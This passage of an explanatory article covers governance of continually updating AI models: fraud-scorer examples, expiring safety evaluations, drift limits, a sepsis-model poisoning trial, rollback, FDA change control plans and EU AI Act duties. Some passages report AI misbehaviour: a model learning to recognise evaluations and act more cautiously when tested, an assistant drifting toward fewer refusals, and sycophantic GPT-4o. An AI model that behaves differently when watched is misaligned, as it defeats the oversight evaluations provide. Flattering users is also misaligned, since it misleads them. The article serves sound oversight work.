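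Watching more groups also makes each alarm less sensitive. If the bank monitors 50 groups of this size and keeps the same total false-alarm probability, each group's alarm threshold rises to about 20.8%, and detecting an error of 40% takes about 103 labelled payments instead of 34. The bank also has to know which groups to watch. Customers who share a faulty version of an app may not belong to any group the bank has defined.

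## Controlling and documenting updates

A safety evaluation describes the version of a model tested. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative argued in January 2026 that evaluations of an updating model expire because ordinary use changes the model after testing.

Its example is a coding assistant that refuses to write malware when evaluators ask for it. After release, users push back on some refusals, often for a legitimate reason, such as testing their own company's security. If the assistant learns from whatever satisfies users, it may gradually refuse less, even if nobody attacks it. It may also learn how to exploit software flaws from conversations with security researchers, which would make the evaluators' report on its abilities outdated. A model's skills and its safety training depend on the same weights, so an update that improves the skills can damage the safety training.

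### Proposals for evaluations that expire

The Initiative proposes four remedies and considers none of them fully developed:

- Limits on drift would require a deployed model to stay within a measurable distance of the evaluated version. A model that moved too far would need a new evaluation.
- Update logs would record what the model learned in use.
- Separation would keep the parts of a model that produce safe behaviour apart from the parts that learn.
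- Continuous certification would replace one-off approval with monitoring that regulators could follow in real time.

Makers of medical devices can already commit to keeping an updated model's test results within a set margin of the original's. Limiting how much test results change is more useful than limiting how much the weights change. When the one-feature fraud scorer learned from a single payment, its weight and bias each changed by only 0.13, but the bank stopped reviewing an entire kind of payment.

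A company that retrains in batches can also record which data went into each version. Recording what the model learned is much harder, because training produces new weights without any description of what they do.

Keeping some weights fixed while others learn is common, but it doesn't reliably preserve safe behaviour. When Feng, Qu and colleagues trained only a small set of added weights, the models still complied with more harmful requests than before, because the output depends on both the fixed and added weights. Rollback is easy, though, since the operator can delete the added weights.

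Continuous certification is the furthest from existing practice. The closest legal duties require companies to monitor their own systems but do not give regulators a live view of them.

The Initiative worries that if operators test an updating model more often, it may learn to pass the tests instead of becoming safe. One way this can happen is that test conversations enter the training data, which an operator can prevent by excluding them. It is harder to deal with a model that has learned to recognise the formal, systematic style of an evaluation and is more cautious in response. Testing on copies of real users' requests would help, though such requests rarely cover the most dangerous cases.

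The Initiative hopes that interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, will eventually provide another way to check updates. If researchers knew, for example, which 50 internal features made a model refuse harmful requests, they could check those features after every update instead of testing large numbers of prompts. Existing methods mostly analyse models with fixed weights, and there are no mature tools for tracking a feature through millions of updates. For now, an operator's main protection is to divide learning into separate releases and check each one.

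### Holding back new data

Suppose the bank trains a copy of its fraud scorer to make each new version, while the current version keeps scoring payments. The bank quarantines new payment data for ten days before training the copy on it. By then most fraud labels have arrived, and someone has probably noticed if a supplier has started sending amounts in cents. The bank can also check whether an unusual share of the examples comes from one card or shop.

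Quarantine doesn't stop a gang that makes 601 genuine purchases with 601 different cards, because every payment is correctly labelled. Quarantine also makes each new version at least ten days out of date.

*AEGIS* (Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues, 2026) tests software for controlling updates to medical AI, using a model that predicts sepsis. The software adds every new batch of records to the training data, retrains the model and then tests it. In the last trial, the researchers added 25,000 records with deliberately corrupted measurements and labels, which made up just over half of the resulting training set. The model's sensitivity (the share of sepsis cases it caught) fell from 82% to 43%. The software correctly rejected the new version, but the corrupted records stayed in the training data, where later versions would learn from them unless someone removed them. Quarantining the new batch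 could have kept them out.

### Testing the new version

The bank then tests the new version on two sets of data. The first is a fixed test set that contains the same labelled payments every time, including some from last Christmas, so it can reveal whether the model has become worse at handling older patterns. It can't cover fraud methods invented after the bank assembled it. The second set, payments from recent weeks, covers newer methods, but most payments that the current version blocked have no labels. If both versions wrongly block the new prepaid cards, neither test will reveal the mistake unless the bank has let some of those payments through at random.

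The choice of measure also matters. In the trial with corrupted records, the sepsis model's AUC fell only slightly, from 0.919 to 0.912. The model still ranked patients well, but it missed more than half of all sepsis cases because their scores no longer reached the alert threshold. A hospital that tested only the AUC would have released the model without detecting this problem.

Using the same test set repeatedly makes it less reliable. Suppose it has 10,000 payments, and each new version disagrees with the current one on 2% of them. If the two are equally good, chance alone will typically make their measured error rates differ by about 0.14 percentage points. If the bank trains 20 versions that are no better than the current one and picks the best, that one will probably look about 0.2 points better. After a year, scores on the test set may have risen steadily without any real improvement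 in the models. The bank can limit the problem by keeping some labelled payments away from the team that builds the models and using them only for occasional checks.

### Silent running and gradual release

A version that passes can next run in shadow mode, where both the old and new versions score every payment but only the old version's score is used. This catches faults that a stored test set would miss, such as a feature that the live system calculates differently from the training software, or a model that is too slow at busy times. It also shows which payments the new version would treat differently.

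Shadow mode can't show how people would react to the new version. Thieves don't adapt to scores that have no effect, and a programmer can't accept or reject a suggestion that never appears on the screen.

The bank therefore releases the new version to 1% of its customers first. If the bank handles 500,000 payments a day, the new version decides about 5,000 of them. Customers whose payments were refused begin to complain, and approved payments begin to produce labels. But if the new version makes a serious mistake on one payment in 10,000, the release has to run for six days to have a 95% chance of including at least one such payment.

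Some effects don't appear in a small release. A navigation app that sends 1% of its drivers down a side street causes no traffic jam there, but it may cause one if it sends all of them. Small releases can also mislead when users like a harmful change, as they did in OpenAI's A/B test of the sycophantic GPT-4o.

### Rolling back

After full release, the bank monitors the scorer's errors, using alarms that account for late labels and repeated checks. If something goes wrong, it can restore the previous version if it has also kept the matching software. The old weights may produce meaningless scores if the new software supplies the features in a different order. Restoring a language-model assistant may also require its old instructions and stored memories.

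Rolling back a model to an earlier version does not restore the conditions in which that version worked. If thieves have found a weakness in a bank's fraud-detection model, for example, the earlier version may have it too. The bank also has to remove the data that caused the problem, or the problem will return the next time the model is trained.

Sometimes there is no good version to return to. Afdideh and colleagues' software evaluates the new and released versions separately, so it can reject an update and also raise an alarm about the model in use, as happened in the trial with corrupted records. In a real hospital, staff would then have to work without the model, or with an older version if one still performed well. The operator should decide before release who can switch the system off and what people will do without it.

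### Twenty small losses

A model can deteriorate even if its operator follows every step. Suppose the scorer catches 90% of frauds, and the bank rejects any update that lowers this figure by more than 0.5 percentage points. Each of the next 20 updates lowers it by 0.3 points, so all 20 pass, and the scorer ends up catching only 84% of frauds. If there are 1,000 frauds a month, it now misses 160 of them instead of 100.

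The bank can prevent this by comparing every update with a fixed reference version as well as with the version before it. With the same 0.5-point limit on the total loss since the reference version, the second update fails because the total reaches 0.6. With a one-point limit, the fourth update fails.

The saved reference version has to stay fixed, but when the old test payments no longer resemble current ones, the bank can compare it with the update on newer payments. The bank then also needs an absolute minimum standard of performance, because the reference version may do badly on new kinds of fraud, and an update could match it and still be poor. If the bank replaces the reference every year, small losses in performance can accumulate again, so each replacement deserves a fuller review than an ordinary update.

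Afdideh and colleagues compared later versions of a sepsis model with both the original model and a fixed minimum sensitivity, and failing either check triggered a clinical review. The original had a sensitivity of 72.3%. One later version scored 70.2%, which was above the 66% minimum, but the software still sent it for review because it was 2.1 percentage points below the original and the permitted loss was 1.5.

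The same test also shows why the comparison with the previous version is still necessary. That version had a sensitivity of 80.9%, so the update had lost more than ten points, but comparison with the fixed reference showed a loss of only two. The update also gave fewer false alarms, so a hospital might have accepted the trade-off, but somebody should have had to decide. The software then approved the next version, although its sensitivity was even lower, at 69.7%. With a permitted loss of 1.5 points, that version should apparently have gone to review too.

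### Change control plans for medical devices

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has turned much of this cycle into a regulatory procedure. A manufacturer normally needs new authorisation for a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. A 2022 law lets it instead describe planned changes in a predetermined change control plan. If the FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again.

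The FDA issued its current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), in August 2025 to replace a version from December 2024. It recommends that a plan have three parts: a description of the planned changes, a modification protocol for developing, testing and introducing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) explains that the protocol should cover data, retraining, performance tests and update procedures, including criteria for rollback. The manufacturer has to assess the changes individually and in combination.

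In its December 2024 text, the FDA addressed accumulated losses by recommending that manufacturers compare an updated device with both the original and the last modified version. It also asked manufacturers who reuse test data to explain how they would avoid learning too much about it. If an update fails its tests for a reason the manufacturer can't resolve, the manufacturer should record the failure and not release the update.

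One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is a hospital monitor that sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The manufacturer's plan allows retraining to reduce false alarms, as long as sensitivity stays within a set margin of the original device's. The manufacturer can release such an update without a new application. But if the retrained model can also predict instability before it begins, the manufacturer must submit a new application before advertising that ability, because the plan contains no tests for it.

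A similar rule limits drift from one product to the next. Many devices reach the US market because they are substantially equivalent to an existing device. If the existing device has a change control plan, the new device must be substantially equivalent to the version from before any changes under the plan. A later version can serve as the comparison only after the FDA has cleared it in a new application.

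*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes an update made under such a plan to Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. The updated version had to meet the original's targets for sensitivity and specificity (the share of people without the disease whom it correctly clears). The manufacturer tested it on patients whose data had not been used in the retraining, and compared its performance in subgroups of patients with that of the previous version.

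### Automatic updates and the number of plans

The FDA doesn't rule out devices that update themselves. Its guidance covers changes that software makes automatically, and in the 2024 text the agency said it would consider plans for them. It also warned that self-updating devices are more complex, suggested that manufacturers set clear boundaries on what can change, and encouraged them to discuss their plans with it early. None of the six examples in that text describes a device that retrains itself. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* states that a plan is "not blanket permission for autonomous learning".

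Few manufacturers use these plans. Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026), in *Use and public reporting of predetermined change control plans*, found that 43 of 794 AI devices authorised by the FDA from 2023 to 2025 (5.4%) had one. Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, reports that 72% of the plans included a list of changes, a protocol, an impact assessment and a way to notify users. Dabek and colleagues consider the low number a missed opportunity and say the barriers are still unknown. Some manufacturers may not intend to change their models, or may prefer to apply again when they do.

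The FDA also has limited means of noticing a slow decline in performance after release. Afdideh and colleagues cite a review of 943 reports involving AI devices in the agency's adverse-event database. A gradual loss of accuracy doesn't count as an adverse event, so nobody has to report it to that database. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), Congress has told the FDA to report whether it needs new powers to oversee how such devices perform in use.

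### The AI Act's rules for systems that keep learning

The EU's AI Act applies its strictest rules to high-risk systems, such as those that assess people's creditworthiness or select job applicants. The Act's credit category excludes systems that detect financial fraud, so these rules would not normally apply to the bank's card scorer, though they would apply to a model that decides who gets a loan.

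If a high-risk system continues to learn after release, Article 15 requires its provider to eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence the system's future inputs. The provider must also take measures against any loops that remain. This would cover a loan model that keeps learning from the repayments of borrowers it approved. The rule doesn't mention frozen models, although they can have feedback loops too.

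Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, to help identify risks and substantial modifications and monitor the system's operation. It doesn't generally require a company to keep every input or every set of weights, and a log without them may not be enough to replay a decision. Under Article 19, providers must keep the logs under their control for at least six months, a minimum much shorter than the ten years in which a manufacturer may face a product liability claim.

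Under Article 72 of the AI Act, providers must also collect and analyse data on how the system performs throughout its life. According to Recital 155, this monitoring is key to dealing with risks from systems that keep learning after release.

Before release, a high-risk system must pass a conformity assessment, a check that it meets the Act's requirements. Article 43 requires a new assessment after a substantial modification. For systems that keep learning, it exempts changes that the provider determined in advance and described in the technical documentation.

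*Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act doesn't specify how detailed this description must be. A description such as "The model will learn from new applications" could cover almost any change. A useful description would state which data the loan model learns from, which tests each version must pass, and how far its results may fall below those of the version that passed the original assessment. Without that limit, a provider could treat each small drop in performance as a planned change.

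Medical devices must also comply with a separate EU regulation, which has its own rules on significant changes. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* reports that the cost of a new assessment often leads manufacturers to sell models that don't change. The reform would add change control plans similar to the FDA's, but they would cover only changes that a manufacturer can foresee when it applies.

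None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for stand-alone systems, but the technical standards that companies need to demonstrate compliance weren't ready. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 moved the date to 2 December 2027. AI systems in regulated products such as medical devices and toys have until 2 August 2028. The regulation took effect on 27 July, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

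According to the law firm Cooley, a company that has lawfully sold at least one unit of a model before the deadline can keep selling that model without meeting the new duties, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. It is unclear how this applies to a loan model that retrains every night, because its code may stay the same for years while its decisions change a great deal. If only the code counts as the design, a provider could release such a model in November 2027 and let it retrain for years without meeting the new duties.

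### Delay, storage and privacy

Careful updating delays fixes. If the bank holds data for ten days, runs the new version silently for three and limits it to a few customers for six, a fix for a new kind of fraud takes at least 19 days to reach everyone. If thieves steal 20,000 euros a day, the wait costs at least 380,000 euros. The bank can respond sooner with a temporary rule, such as sending every payment of the new kind to a reviewer. OpenAI did something similar with GPT-4o when it changed the model's instructions before restoring the old weights. But such a rule skips most of the tests, so it should expire automatically unless someone renews it.

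Cursor runs its tests within a cycle of about five hours, which shows that checks needn't take weeks. But tests this short can't measure whether users will still be satisfied a month later.

The amount of storage needed depends mostly on the inputs. A language model with ten billion weights takes up about 20 gigabytes at two bytes per weight. A company that released a new version every five hours and kept them all would need about 35 terabytes a year, which fits on two large hard drives. If the same model answers a million requests a day and reads 100,000 tokens for each, the inputs take up around 146 terabytes a year before compression. A fraud scorer's inputs would need far less space, and video from a fleet of cars could need far more.

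Privacy law may prevent a company from keeping inputs even when it can afford to store them. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires companies to keep personal data no longer than they need it, and lets people ask for its deletion in some circumstances. A company can keep data that it needs for legal claims, but a bank would struggle to justify keeping every customer's payment records indefinitely in case one of them sues. If the bank deletes records from its fixed test set, it has to rerun the reference version of its model on the remaining ones before it can compare that version fairly with an updated one.

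The bank could instead store a digital fingerprint of each input, a short code calculated from the data. The fingerprint can later prove that a record is unaltered, but nobody can use it to reconstruct the payment or replay the decision. Another compromise is to keep all inputs for six months, then keep only those for disputed payments and a random 1% of the rest. The sample would still be good enough for comparing versions. But if a customer first complains about a refused payment in the eighth month, there is a 99% chance that the bank can no longer rerun the decision.
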